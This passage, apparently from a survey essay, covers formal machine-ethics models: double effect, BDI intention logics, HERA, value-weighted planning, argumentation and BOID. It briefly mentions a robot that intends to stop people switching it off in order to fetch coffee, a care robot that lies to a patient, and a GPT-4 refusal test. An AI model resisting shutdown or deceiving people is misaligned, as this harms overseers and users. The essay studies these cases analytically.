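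One objection concerns how finely we describe the plan. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber needs the enemy only to *believe*, until the war ends, that the children are dead. His plan would work equally well if the children could lie still and recover later, so Terror Bomber could claim that he never intended their deaths. Most people find this excuse absurd, but a program could accidentally pass an ethical check in the same way. The formulas "appear_dead(children)" and "dead(children)" are different, so a check that searches the agent's intentions only for the second would not flag the first.

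Other philosophers, including Judith Jarvis Thomson, deny that intentions bear on whether an act is permissible. Someone deciding whether to authorise a raid needs to know what it would achieve and whom it would kill, and the pilot's intentions change neither. This seems to me a strong objection to using the doctrine to test single acts. But the intentions of an agent that keeps acting matter in another way, because they indicate what it will do if circumstances change. We would much rather have a robot that stops pursuing a harm once it no longer expects the harm to occur.

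Researchers also have a practical reason to model the doctrine. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) cites experiments in which people's choices in moral dilemmas followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical background. The paper infers that machines expected to decide such cases as humans do should be able to apply it. However, the experiments are only evidence of how people judge, and people could be judging badly.

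### How BDI logics treat an expected side effect

A logic of intention must let an agent expect an effect without intending it. Defining "the agent intends φ" as "φ is true in every future the agent has chosen" fails this requirement, because the agent then also intends everything it believes will accompany φ.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, solve the problem by building intention out of a commitment that they call a persistent goal. An agent has φ as a persistent goal, written P-GOAL(φ), when three things are true:

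- BEL(¬φ): she believes that φ is not true yet.
- GOAL(later φ): φ comes true later in every future compatible with her choices.
- She keeps GOAL(later φ) at least until BEL(φ) ∨ BEL(□¬φ), where □ means "always". That is, she keeps it until she believes that φ is true or that it never will be.

A further version makes the goal depend on a reason *r*, and the agent may also drop the goal when she believes *r* is false (BEL(¬r)). An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having done the action while believing she was about to do it.

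*Intention is choice with commitment* gives the example of a visit to the dentist. A woman intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt. Every future she has chosen contains pain, so GOAL(later pain) is true. But P-GOAL(pain) can be false, because she is not committed to the pain. If she learned of a good anaesthetic, she would drop the pain from her chosen futures without first believing that it had happened or never could. An agent in this theory therefore need not intend every side effect it foresees.

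Rao and Georgeff's logic of possible worlds reaches the same verdict by another route. In it, the following can all be true together:

- INTEND(inevitable ◇filled): she intends that the tooth gets filled whatever happens.
- BEL(inevitable □(filled → pain)): she believes that a filling always brings pain.
- ¬INTEND(inevitable ◇pain): she does not intend pain.

"Inevitable" here means "on every branch of the future". Strong realism requires each world she believes possible to have a matching world among her goals, and each goal world to have a matching world among her intentions. It does not require the reverse, so her intention worlds can include one in which the dentist fills the tooth painlessly, even though she believes this won't happen. She intends only what holds in all her intention worlds, so one such world makes INTEND(inevitable ◇pain) false.

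This difference affects what an ethical check can detect. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the children's deaths are among Strategic Bomber's goals, in the broad sense of the term, because they occur in every future he has chosen. A check that examines his goals will therefore find them. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the deaths may appear only among his beliefs, so a check that examines only goals and intentions could miss them. Neither logic specifies how the agent should weigh an expected harm.

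An agent also needs to keep track of which attitude each conclusion came from. Broersen describes a person who merely wants to visit the dentist, to see the dentist's new Tesla, and who believes that dental visits hurt. The four-attitude design he examines derives "pain", which is wrong as a desire because the person doesn't want the pain, and wrong as a belief because the person hasn't decided to go.

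### Working out an intention from what would change the choice

BDI logics take an agent's intentions as given. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention by what the agent wants and what it believes causes what. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome when some other action would become just as good for the agent if the outcome were guaranteed under that action.

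In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. We can add numbers by supposing that the payout is worth 10 to him, the trouble of starting the fire is worth −4, and the car is worth 0. Burning the garage then gives him 6, and leaving it alone gives him 0. If he were going to get the payout anyway, leaving the garage alone would give him 10 and he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still give him 0 and he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

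In symbols, let π be the policy the agent follows, π′ an alternative, and EU the expected utility. Let Y be a set of outcomes that includes the one in question. The agent intends the outcome if, for some π′ and Y,

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it),

and no smaller set would do. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed. The requirement that the set be as small as possible keeps out idle extras. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no one of these would have been enough. Guaranteeing all three would remove her reason to give, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but guaranteeing that as well adds nothing, so she doesn't intend it.

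Under this definition, as in Bratman's account, Terror Bomber intends to kill the children and Strategic Bomber does not. If something else were certain to kill the children, Terror Bomber would not need to bomb, but Strategic Bomber would still need to destroy the factory. The definition also counts necessary means as intended. If a robot can fetch coffee only by stopping people from switching it off, it intends to stop them, even if coffee is its only listed goal.

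Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviourally, for systems whose beliefs and utilities nobody can inspect. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent then acts differently, as it would if it had intended that outcome. This test can show that a BDI program's record of its intentions is misleading. Suppose Kim has already given Mr Hale his tablets, but the robot's delivery plan doesn't check for this, so the robot brings him a second dose. By the behavioural definition, the robot never intended him to receive his medicine, even though "deliver the tablets" is on its intention stack. It also fails Bratman's tests, because it doesn't adjust its conduct to the outcome.

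Behaviour can also mislead the observer. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user, because its behaviour changed once that outcome was guaranteed. But the added sentence also named the explosive in plain English, which may have changed how the model interpreted the text or how much weight it gave to avoiding harm. The test works only if the observer's causal model matches the agent's.

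Others want to measure degrees of intention. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes an "intention quotient" for reviewing a system's behaviour after an accident and helping to decide who is responsible.

### Double effect in the HERA system

HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") is a software library that applies several ethical principles to a described situation. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, represent a situation by its possible actions and their consequences, the causal links between them, a number for how good or bad each one is, and a list of what the agent intends by each action. Martin Mose Bentzen had already worked out the logic in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*, which determines whether double effect permits an action by checking whether a formula is true.

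HERA uses a simple test of causation. One thing causes another, written x ⇝ y, if both are true and y would have been false without x. An action *a* is permissible if it meets all of these conditions, where *u* is the number for good or bad, I*c* means that the agent intends consequence *c*, and *c* and *d* range over the consequences that the action causes:

| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | u(a) ≥ 0 |
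| The agent intends nothing bad | If I*c*, then u(c) ≥ 0 |
| The agent intends something good | For some *c*, I*c* and u(c) > 0 |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Never c ⇝ d with u(c) < 0 and u(d) > 0 |
| The good outweighs the bad | The *u* values of the consequences add up to more than 0 |

Lindner and colleagues apply the conditions of double effect to a care robot that lies to an unmotivated man, Mr Smith, telling him that the robot will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. He believes the lie, becomes motivated, exercises and gets healthier. The false belief scores −1 and his health +5, so the total favours the lie, but double effect forbids it because his health depends on the false belief. In the trolley problem, the principle permits pulling the lever, because the one man's death does nothing to save the five.

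A third result is harder to accept. A boat is about to sink with everyone aboard, and the crew can save the other three by throwing the heaviest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this, although many people would say that the crew would be killing him. He would have drowned anyway, so by HERA's test the crew's act does not cause his death, and HERA leaves the death out of its assessment.

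HERA also depends on the modeller to list the agent's intentions. For the lie, Lindner and colleagues list only the lie and Mr Smith's health. But under Ward's definition, the robot also intends the false belief, because it would have no need to lie if Mr Smith were going to hold that belief anyway. HERA still prohibits the lie through its rule against bad means. That rule protects against a modeller omitting an unwelcome intention, provided the causal links are right.

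Govindarajulu and Bringsjord represent beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly in their version and use a theorem prover to derive conclusions about them. They treat a bad effect as unintended whenever the prover cannot derive an intention to cause it from the information it has been given. Like "not" in Jason, this condition is easier to pass when the agent's information is incomplete. They also propose a condition that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, but leave it for future work.

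Even in a simple causal model, whether double effect permits a plan can depend on how the causal links are drawn. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that should get people out during a fire at night. People can leave only if they can see, and they can see only if the lights are on. The developers gave "lights on" a value of −1, for using electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. The system would not evacuate people, because double effect forbids using a bad means to a good end, and "lights on" was a bad means. The developers had missed this, and at first they couldn't agree on a remedy. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, which would make it a side effect instead of a means and so permit the evacuation.

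BDI agents carry out plans with several steps, which makes the question about means harder. In their 2019 work on plans, Lindner and colleagues use the agent's goals in place of a separate list of intentions. They test whether a harmful effect is a means by deleting it from the plan and checking whether the goal still comes about. If a bystander stops the trolley by pushing a man off a footbridge onto the track, deleting the man's death means that the five die, so his death is a means to saving them. Deleting one effect at a time is not enough. If a plan lights a room with both a lamp and a candle, removing either one leaves the room lit, and only removing both shows that the light mattered. The program may have to try every combination, and a plan with 30 occurrences of an effect has over a billion. Lindner and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids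 such rapid growth in running time in the worst case.

### Side effects that nobody represented

All these methods sort only effects that are already in the agent's beliefs or in somebody's model. Suppose the care robot delivers tablets at night, and its motor wakes six patients. The delivery scores +5 and each patient woken scores −1. The total is −1, so double effect forbids the delivery, provided the model includes the noise. If the model leaves it out, the total is +5 and the robot sets off without having made any judgement about the patients' sleep.

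A better definition of intention would not help here. Cohen and Levesque's agent cannot foresee noise that it has no belief about, and Ward's definition has no outcome to hold fixed. A goal that nobody gets hurt doesn't help either, unless the robot also has the information that losing sleep counts as getting hurt. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes this criticism of HERA, in which a person has to build the causal models in advance and the agent cannot revise them when it meets new information or a new environment.

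Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge this limit and partly address it. Their robot can be unsure whether people value an outcome and can learn from praise and blame. In their example, the robot starts out 50% confident that cakes are good, and one instance of praise for a cake raises its confidence to 80%. But the model must already include cakes. Learning that an action has an effect nobody listed is a different problem, which they leave to future work. Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* also lists as an open question how an agent gets the information it needs to start ethical reasoning.

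Broersen says that the real moral source of an agent with hand-written moral rules is the programmer who wrote them. The same is true of an agent with a hand-written causal model. Whoever models a delivery as affecting Mr Hale, but not the people asleep along the corridor, has already decided whose interests the robot can consider.

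## How can values and emotions decide between plans?

If somebody adds the sleeping patients to the care robot's causal model, the robot can foresee that delivering the tablets at night would help Mr Hale and wake six other people. It still can't decide whether helping him justifies waking them, because its beliefs only describe the two effects and its goal of delivering the tablets concerns only one of them. Some designers therefore give the agent another attitude, such as a set of values or a capacity to anticipate emotions, which it uses to evaluate options and choose between plans.

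### Why beliefs and goals may not be enough

*Decisions Based upon Multiple Values* (Antunes and Coelho, 1999) proposed an early design of this kind, the Beliefs, Values and Goals (BVG) architecture, in which an agent evaluates a situation along several dimensions at once. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes beliefs as what the agent knows, goals as what it wants, and values as what it likes. It also explains that BDI models filter desires into intentions but leave the choice between them mostly unexplored. A BVG agent makes that choice with its values and uses the consequences of its actions to adjust later decisions.

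Antunes and Coelho hold that values cannot be reduced to beliefs, goals or a combination of the two. One reason to agree is that an agent can achieve a goal and then drop it. A person who wants lunch stops wanting it once she has eaten, but if she values her health, that value also affects how she travels and when she sleeps. A maintenance goal lasts too, but it prompts action only when something threatens it. Valuing her health can help her choose between two plans even when neither threatens it.

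Designers often take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. According to Boissier and colleagues, he first identified 56 basic values in 10 types, such as security, achievement and benevolence, and later refined the types into 19. The types reflect people's bodily needs, their need to coordinate, and the needs of groups. People largely share these values but rank them differently. Schwartz arranges them in a circle in which neighbours support each other and opposites conflict. For example, achievement conflicts with benevolence when an employer makes more profit by paying low wages.

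Schwartz's theory describes what people care about, which is not always what they ought to care about. Its list of values includes power over other people as well as benevolence, so choosing by those values does not by itself make an agent ethical.

### How a care robot could choose a meal

Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues (2017), in *No Pizza for You*, turned the idea into a method for Jason programs. Their example is a robot that orders and serves a meal to an elderly person. It can serve a frozen meal, toast, or pizza from one of two companies, a local one within walking distance and a cheaper multinational that they call "evil". The values that matter are desire (getting the meal the user wants), health, wealth and sustainability.

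The programmer first annotates plans with their effects on these values. Eating pizza changes health by −5, for instance, and choosing pizza changes desire by +20. The user's priorities then take three numbers for each value *v*:

- T(v), the target, which stays constant.
- S(v), the current level of satisfaction, which falls over time if nothing promotes the value.
- sal(v, g), the salience, or how much the value matters for the goal *g*.

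The current importance of a value combines all three:

importance(v) = sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

A value has importance only while it is below its target. The shortfall is squared, so a value 80 points below target is 16 times as important as an equally salient value 20 points below. Someone who cares a lot about money but currently has plenty will therefore give it little weight.

The robot works out the level at which each complete course of action would leave its four values, adds up the importance of the values at those levels, and takes the course with the smallest total. It must evaluate plans together because the choice of meal determines how to prepare it, and the robot can walk to the pizza company only if it chose the local one and the weather is good. Cranefield and colleagues therefore translate the whole goal-plan tree into a set of constraints and give it to a standard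 solver. The solver returns one plan for each goal, and an extra test in the context conditions lets only those plans run. Where the outcome depends on the weather, the solver uses the average. Because the method examines the whole tree before the robot acts, it also provides some of the lookahead that standard BDI programs lack.

In the main example, the four values are equally salient and every target is 100. The user's current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Cranefield and colleagues report that the solver chose local pizza, but their formula gives a different answer when we work it out by hand. The frozen meal would leave desire at 120, which is above target and adds nothing. It would leave the other values 40, 27 and 65 points short, and the squares of those numbers add up to 6,554. The same calculation for every meal gives these totals,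 where lower is better:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| "Evil" pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal should rank first and local pizza third. Pizza's main advantage is that the user wants it, but desire is already above its target, so the extra 20 points have no effect. The error could be in the printed numbers, the printed formula or the program.

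Cranefield and colleagues also report how the robot's choice changes with the user's priorities. If all four values are equally important, the robot serves the frozen meal, and if wealth overrides everything else, it serves toast. If wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, it orders the "evil" pizza, which they attribute to the cost saving. The saving explains why the robot chooses it over local pizza, but the frozen meal is even cheaper and also healthier, so the robot can choose the "evil" pizza only if the user's desire for pizza outweighs both advantages.

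The evaluation covered only this scenario, which translated into 194 variables and 370 constraints. The solver took about 0.23 seconds on average over ten runs, so the translation runs quickly on a small problem. No users judged the meals, and the evaluation did not include a rival method or a larger tree. Cranefield and colleagues leave for future work both scalability and a way to explain the agent's behaviour by its values. Still, their method keeps each value separate and states how to combine them, so a reader can find the discrepancy by redoing the arithmetic.

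### Arguing about what to do

Another approach treats each option as the conclusion of an argument, which other arguments can attack. In *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney give BDI agents a standard form of argument for an action. The form consists of the circumstances, the action, its result, the goal the result achieves, and the value the goal promotes.

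They apply it to a well-known moral problem. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla, who is also diabetic, keeps insulin in her house, but Hal does not have permission to enter. His argument has all five parts:

- Circumstances: Hal has no insulin.
- Action: he breaks into Carla's house and takes some of hers.
- Result: he has insulin.
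- Goal: he stays alive.
- Value: respect for life.

Eleven critical questions then suggest ways to attack the argument. Some concern facts, such as whether the circumstances are as the agent believes and whether the action would have the stated result. Others ask whether a different action would achieve the same goal, or whether the action has a side effect that demotes some value. Carla can use the question about side effects to raise two objections, that the break-in violates her property rights and that losing her insulin would endanger her life.

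An attack on an argument fails if the agent ranks the value behind that argument above the value behind the attack. Otherwise, the attack defeats the argument. Arguments about facts carry the value "truth", which always ranks highest because nobody can choose what is the case. The agent then looks for the largest set of arguments that do not defeat one another and can defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them. The actions those arguments support become the agent's intentions.

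If the agent ranks life above property, Carla's objection about her property fails and Hal may take the insulin. If it ranks property higher, the objection succeeds and he may not. Her other objection appeals to life, as his argument does, so it would succeed under either ranking. Hal can answer it only with the fact that Carla has plenty of insulin and will not die if he takes some.

Atkinson and colleagues then add another option, in which Hal takes the insulin and later replaces it. This respects Carla's property, so it defeats her objection about property under either ranking. Hal may therefore take the insulin as long as he compensates her.

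This is closer to deliberation than adding up a score is. A new fact or option can change the decision, and each change comes with a reason that Hal or Carla could state. With a fixed score, compensation could make a difference only after someone had added it as another option and given it numbers. But no argument in the example supports ranking life above property. The agent is given that ranking, much as the meal robot is given its targets and saliences.

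A ranking of values also ignores how much each value is at stake. Atkinson and colleagues record how strongly each goal promotes or demotes a value, on a scale from −1 to 1, but their attacks use only the number's sign. An agent that ranked life first would let a tiny risk to somebody's life outweigh the loss of a house.

The treatment of uncertainty is more worrying. Carla concedes that the danger to her life is only an assumption before Hal mentions her ample supply. That concession counts as an argument about facts, so it ranks highest and is enough to defeat her objection. An agent that applied the same rule elsewhere could dismiss any harm that was likely but not certain. For example, a hospital robot could wrongly ignore a possible allergy because nobody had confirmed it.

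### Consequences, rules or virtues?

Trevor Bench-Capon, who helped develop this method, later compared it with other ways of building an ethical agent. *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* (Bench-Capon, 2019) covers only agents that behave as an ethical person would. For these agents, the designer does the moral thinking and decides whether to give the agent a utility function, a set of rules or a ranking of values.

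He tests the approaches on a version of Aesop's fable of the ant and the grasshopper. In summer, an agent can either play or work to build up food. In winter, an agent that played has to ask a worker for food, and dies if the worker refuses. The worker has enough to share, but misses a feast if it gives its surplus away.

| | Consequentialist | Deontological | Virtue-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | A utility function and a way to search through outcomes | Rules | A ranking of values or needs |
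| Summer | Work, because playing risks death | Work, because the rules forbid play | Work, because playing is imprudent or selfish |
| Winter, when the grasshopper asks for food | Refuse in the end, to discourage idleness, perhaps after a pardon or two | Refuse, unless an exception allowed her to play | Refuse out of justice, or pardon a first offence out of tolerance |
| Excuse if the choice turns out badly | It maximised expected utility | It obeyed the rules | It names the values it preferred and the arguments it accepted |

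Bench-Capon uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs for the virtue-based agent. In this hierarchy, food is more basic than companionship, and companionship is more basic than personal fulfilment. An agent is selfish if it puts its own less basic need above another agent's more basic one, and altruistic if it gives priority to the other agent's more basic need. For example, a grasshopper is selfish if she plays and expects the ant to give up the communal feast for her.

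The approaches also differ when the designer has overlooked something. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun. A consequentialist ant whose model contains no guns refuses her the food, and she shoots him. By his own theory he chose wrongly, though perhaps excusably. A rule-following ant may also get shot, but he did the right thing because he followed the rules. If the grasshopper warns an ant that reasons with arguments that he will die if he refuses, he can accept this as a new argument and hand over the food, though he can also be fooled by a bluff.

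Bench-Capon concludes that rules suit small systems whose designer can foresee every situation, and that consequentialism suits larger problems that are still well defined, such as chess. He recommends the virtue-based approach when the designer cannot define the problem well enough and the agent therefore needs information from others.

Bench-Capon's comparison favours his own method more than it should. His rule-following agent is the simplest kind, in which the designer removes every forbidden action from its options. It cannot consider breaking a rule and keeps no record of the rules it follows, so it has no explicit ethics to report. His virtue-based agent has a full system of argumentation, and its ability to learn from others and explain itself comes largely from that system. Bench-Capon notes that argumentation could also explain decisions based on rules, so the comparison supports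 argumentation better than it supports virtue ethics. It is also a thought experiment, with no trials of competing agents.

### Choosing by anticipated guilt

People often decide against an act because they expect to feel guilty afterwards. Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo build this kind of anticipation into a BDI agent in *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (2013). Before it acts, the agent estimates four emotions for each plan. It expects joy if the plan achieves its personal goals and distress if the plan makes other personal goals unachievable. It expects pride if the plan restores a value that is under threat and self-reproach if the plan violates one.

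Each estimate adds up the importance of the goals or values involved, multiplies the sum by the plan's probability of success, P, and divides by its cost in effort, E. The importance of a value is the agent's own ranking of it plus the degree to which society shares it. The four estimates combine into one score:

score = (P ÷ E) × (joy + pride − distress − self-reproach)

In their example, Max wants a chocolate that belongs to Mary. He can steal it, which violates honesty, or ask her for it, which is less likely to work. They give no numbers, so suppose the chocolate is worth 0.8 to Max, honesty has an importance of 1.1, and both plans take 1 unit of effort. Stealing succeeds 90% of the time and scores 0.9 × (0.8 − 1.1) = −0.27. Asking succeeds half the time and scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so Max asks. If honesty had an importance of only 0.2, stealing would score 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.54 and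 he would steal.

The formula goes wrong when every available plan is bad. Suppose Max can only choose between two thefts, and one takes twice the effort. The easy theft scores −0.27, but dividing by the effort raises the hard one's score to −0.135, so Max picks the hard one. For the same reason, he would prefer a theft that was less likely to succeed. The procedure returns the highest-scoring plan even if its score is negative, so Max could choose the theft that takes the most effort and is least likely to succeed. Subtracting the effort instead of dividing by it would avoid the preference for harder thefts. The preference for unlikely ones arises because the formula counts self-reproach only if the theft succeeds, although a person can also feel guilty for having tried.

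Battaglino and colleagues left implementation and testing to future work. In their design, when an agent believes that something threatens one of its values, it also adopts a goal of restoring that value. For example, if Max sees a robber attack an old woman, he gains a new reason to step in. After acting, the agent evaluates the result and can express pride, remorse or gratitude, which may make a virtual companion more believable.

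When an agent chooses between plans, though, anticipated emotion is another weighted score, which the agent can calculate without feeling anything. The motive is also odd, because Max leaves the chocolate alone to avoid feeling bad, whereas we would expect an honest person to leave it because it belongs to Mary.

### Finding out what people value

In all these designs, somebody has to decide what the agent values. Cranefield's robot serves its user's priorities, but a programmer writes the annotations that determine what counts as healthy or sustainable. Under the printed formula, changing one annotation can change the meal. If the frozen meal improved sustainability by 5 points instead of 15, its total would rise to 7,954 and the robot would serve toast, the least healthy option. Cranefield and colleagues do not explain how to measure such an effect.

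Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, wants agents to learn what values mean from the people concerned. She defines a value-aware AI as one that identifies and understands a human's value system, abides by it, and explains behaviour in terms of it. Her group is working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and being just. Doctors review patient cases, each recording the patient's condition, the action taken and how the condition changed. They mark whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. An algorithm will then search for the formulas that best fit their answers. The study was still under way when Osman described it.

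Such formulas would have better support than numbers a programmer made up, but they would describe how doctors understand the principles. Patients might disagree, especially about what respects their autonomy. Osman's work with firefighters raises a similar problem. Fire departments differ in their values, and recruits bring their own. Her group is using simulations to help align recruits' values with their department's, which assumes that the department's values should prevail.

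When no single person's values should prevail, the agent needs a way to combine the values of several people. Osman suggested either aggregating individual value systems into a collective one or helping the group reach agreement through argument and negotiation. When she wrote, research on aggregation had only begun to attract attention, and she called research on value-based explanation underdeveloped. The call for papers for the August 2026 workshop *Value Engineering in AI* (VALE 2026) in Bremen still listed aggregation, conflict resolution and explanation among its topics.

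Other recent designs leave the evaluation to a language model. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), the model receives a written instruction to compare the estimated value gains of several plans, choose one and justify the choice. It must look for the greatest expected gain and also for the best trade-off between gain, cost and feasibility, but it gets no formula for combining them, so we can't recalculate its choice by hand as we can for the pizza. Instructions about values do affect how such agents act. In the experiments in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), web-browsing agents with the same value in their instructions acted alike, while those with different values acted differently. One agent, told that its user valued tradition, looked for family-owned or long-established cafés.

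### Can an agent compare different values?

Even if everyone agrees on the numbers, an agent that adds them up treats a gain in one value as able to make up for a loss in another. In the meal example, ten points of health can compensate for some number of points of wealth. People often make such trades, as when they pay more for better food. But some comparisons don't seem to have an answer. Suppose Mr Hale cannot decide between a private room and a shared one where he would have company. If the two were equal for him, a small discount on the private room should make him choose it. If he still cannot decide, neither room is better for him, and they aren't equal either. Some philosophers call such options incomparable. A program that compares total scores cannot represent this, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

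Cranefield and colleagues avoid part of the problem of comparing values by requiring that conflicting values are never both important at once. This makes the arithmetic easier, but it rules out many of the cases in which people most need to think about ethics, such as when a nurse has to choose between her career and caring for her sick father this month. Ranking values still involves comparing them. An agent that ranks life above property has decided that no amount of property can outweigh a life.

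A more cautious agent could reject an option only when some other option is at least as good on every value and better on one. It would never have to trade one value against another, but it would often fail to reach a decision. None of the four meals is at least as good as another on all four values, so this agent could not reject even the toast. The robot could ask the user what she wants for lunch, but asking is not always possible, as when the people affected are six sleeping patients who might mind the noise.

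## Should obligations be a separate attitude?

The care robot may be unable to ask the six patients about the noise, but the hospital can protect them with a rule that the robot must not drive along the corridors between 10 pm and 6 am. Even if the robot has no value or goal concerned with sleep, it can recognise that it ought to stay where it is while still wanting to deliver Mr Hale's tablets. Some researchers therefore give the agent a fourth attitude, obligation, alongside belief, desire and intention.

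### The case for a fourth attitude

The quiet-hours rule is hard to represent as a belief, a desire or an intention. If the robot only believes that the rule exists, the belief doesn't affect its behavior until a plan uses it. If a programmer stores the rule as a desire, the robot can't distinguish the hospital's demands from its own desires, so it can't explain that it stayed put only because the rule required it. Storing the rule as an intention would mean that the robot had already decided to comply, but it can acknowledge an obligation before deciding whether to meet it.

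The programmer could instead write every plan so that the robot never drives at night. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) consider the view that programs already model ideal behaviour and so don't need explicit norms. They answer with the computer scientist Frank Dignum's argument that an autonomous agent can violate its obligations, typically because it wants something else more. An agent also has to drop an obligation when two conflict, as when an honest answer would be impolite. If Mr Hale urgently needed his tablets at midnight, a robot with the rule built into its plans could not consider breaking it.

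This argument depends on the agent having motives of its own. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes NoA, a design whose agents always comply with norms because they have no goals or values that might conflict with them.

A defender of the desire-belief model could object that recognising an obligation is just a belief, and that caring about it is just a desire. As with intentions, a programmer can store obligations separately whether or not this is right, and what matters is what the program can do with that store.

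### How BOID resolves conflicts

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each attitude is a set of rules of the form α ↪ w, meaning "if α, then w". The agent starts from its observations and uses the rules to build an "extension", a set of conclusions E. A rule is applicable when α is in E and ¬w is not, so a rule cannot contradict a conclusion the agent has already drawn. A function ρ gives every rule a number. The agent picks the applicable rule with the lowest number, adds its w to E and repeats until nothing new follows.

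Whenever an obligation, intention or desire adds a conclusion, the agent returns to its beliefs through a feedback loop to work out what else would follow. Broersen and colleagues use an example from Dignum and others to show why the agent should do this before it commits itself. Al has promised a task to Bob and an incompatible one to Chris. If he decides not to do Bob's task, he ought to tell Bob. That duty doesn't exist until he decides, but he should consider it beforehand along with the two promises, because the task may be trivial while failing to warn Bob would make Al look unreliable.

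Broersen and colleagues list fifteen kinds of conflict. Four occur within a single attitude, and the other eleven each involve a different combination of two, three or four attitudes. A man who wants to smoke in his non-smoking office has a desire that conflicts with an obligation. If he ought to visit his mother-in-law on a weekend when he plans to attend a conference, his obligation conflicts with an intention.

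The order in which the agent applies its attitudes settles such conflicts, because earlier conclusions block later ones. Six of the 24 possible orders start with beliefs, and Broersen and colleagues call agents that use them realistic. An agent that puts desires before beliefs is a wishful thinker. For example, it concludes that it will take a long vacation even though it knows it can't get time off work.

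| Order | Type of agent |
|---|---|
| BIOD | Social and stable: keeps its earlier intentions, then puts obligations before desires |
| BIDO | Selfish and stable: keeps its earlier intentions, then puts desires before obligations |
| BOID, BODI | Social: obligations override desires and earlier intentions |
| BDIO, BDOI | Selfish: desires override obligations and earlier intentions |

A conference trip shows the difference. The agent intends to go, and a secretary has already booked an expensive ticket. The agent ought not to spend too much on the trip, but it would like a good hotel. In the rules below, "true" marks a rule that has no condition:

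```
belief:      true                            ↪ expensive_ticket
belief:      expensive_ticket & ¬overspend   ↪ cheap_hotel
belief:      expensive_ticket & ¬cheap_hotel ↪ overspend
intention:   true                            ↪ conference
obligation:  conference                      ↪ ¬overspend
desire:      true                            ↪ ¬cheap_hotel
```

| Stage | Social agent (BIOD) | Selfish agent (BIDO) |
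|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The ticket is expensive | The ticket is expensive |
| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Next attitude | Obligation: don't overspend | Desire: avoid the cheap hotel |
| Back to beliefs | The hotel must be cheap | The trip will cost too much |
| Last attitude | The desire for a good hotel is blocked | The obligation not to overspend is blocked |

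These rules correct the published ones, which pair the cheap hotel with the cheap ticket and omit the belief that a good hotel plus an expensive ticket means overspending. Under the published rules, the selfish agent would book the good hotel and still conclude that it was not overspending.

A social agent can also break its obligations. If a stable social agent intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it ought to visit its mother, it still goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. A care robot of this type that set off at five minutes to ten would keep driving after the quiet hours began.

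Somebody has to choose the agent's type, and the best type may change during a task. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes software that lets a human controller set how strictly an agent follows norms and change the setting later, for example during an urgent rescue. The software simulates the resulting plans so that policy makers can see a policy's effects and revise it.

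BOID's agent types are crude because each one ranks whole attitudes. A social agent gives up its most important desire for its most trivial obligation, and a selfish agent does the reverse. The types also don't help when two obligations conflict. One version of the program then applies whichever rule comes first in the file. An agent that chose honesty over politeness this way would have no reason to give for its choice. Another version can build several extensions and select one, but Broersen and colleagues leave the method of selection to further research. They list several options, including random choice, and say that each has drawbacks.

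### Would BOID be ethical?

Jan Broersen returned to the design in his 2020 talk and gave examples in which it seems to go wrong. In one, an agent intends to go to a party. If it goes, it wants to drive, and it is obliged to drink with its friends. If it drives, it intends not to drink. Under the order BIOD, the agent concludes first that it will go to the party, then that it will drink, and then that it will drive. The earlier conclusion that it will drink blocks its intention not to drink when driving. The social agent therefore drinks and drives, because it never reasons backwards from the drinking to conclude that it should leave the car at home.

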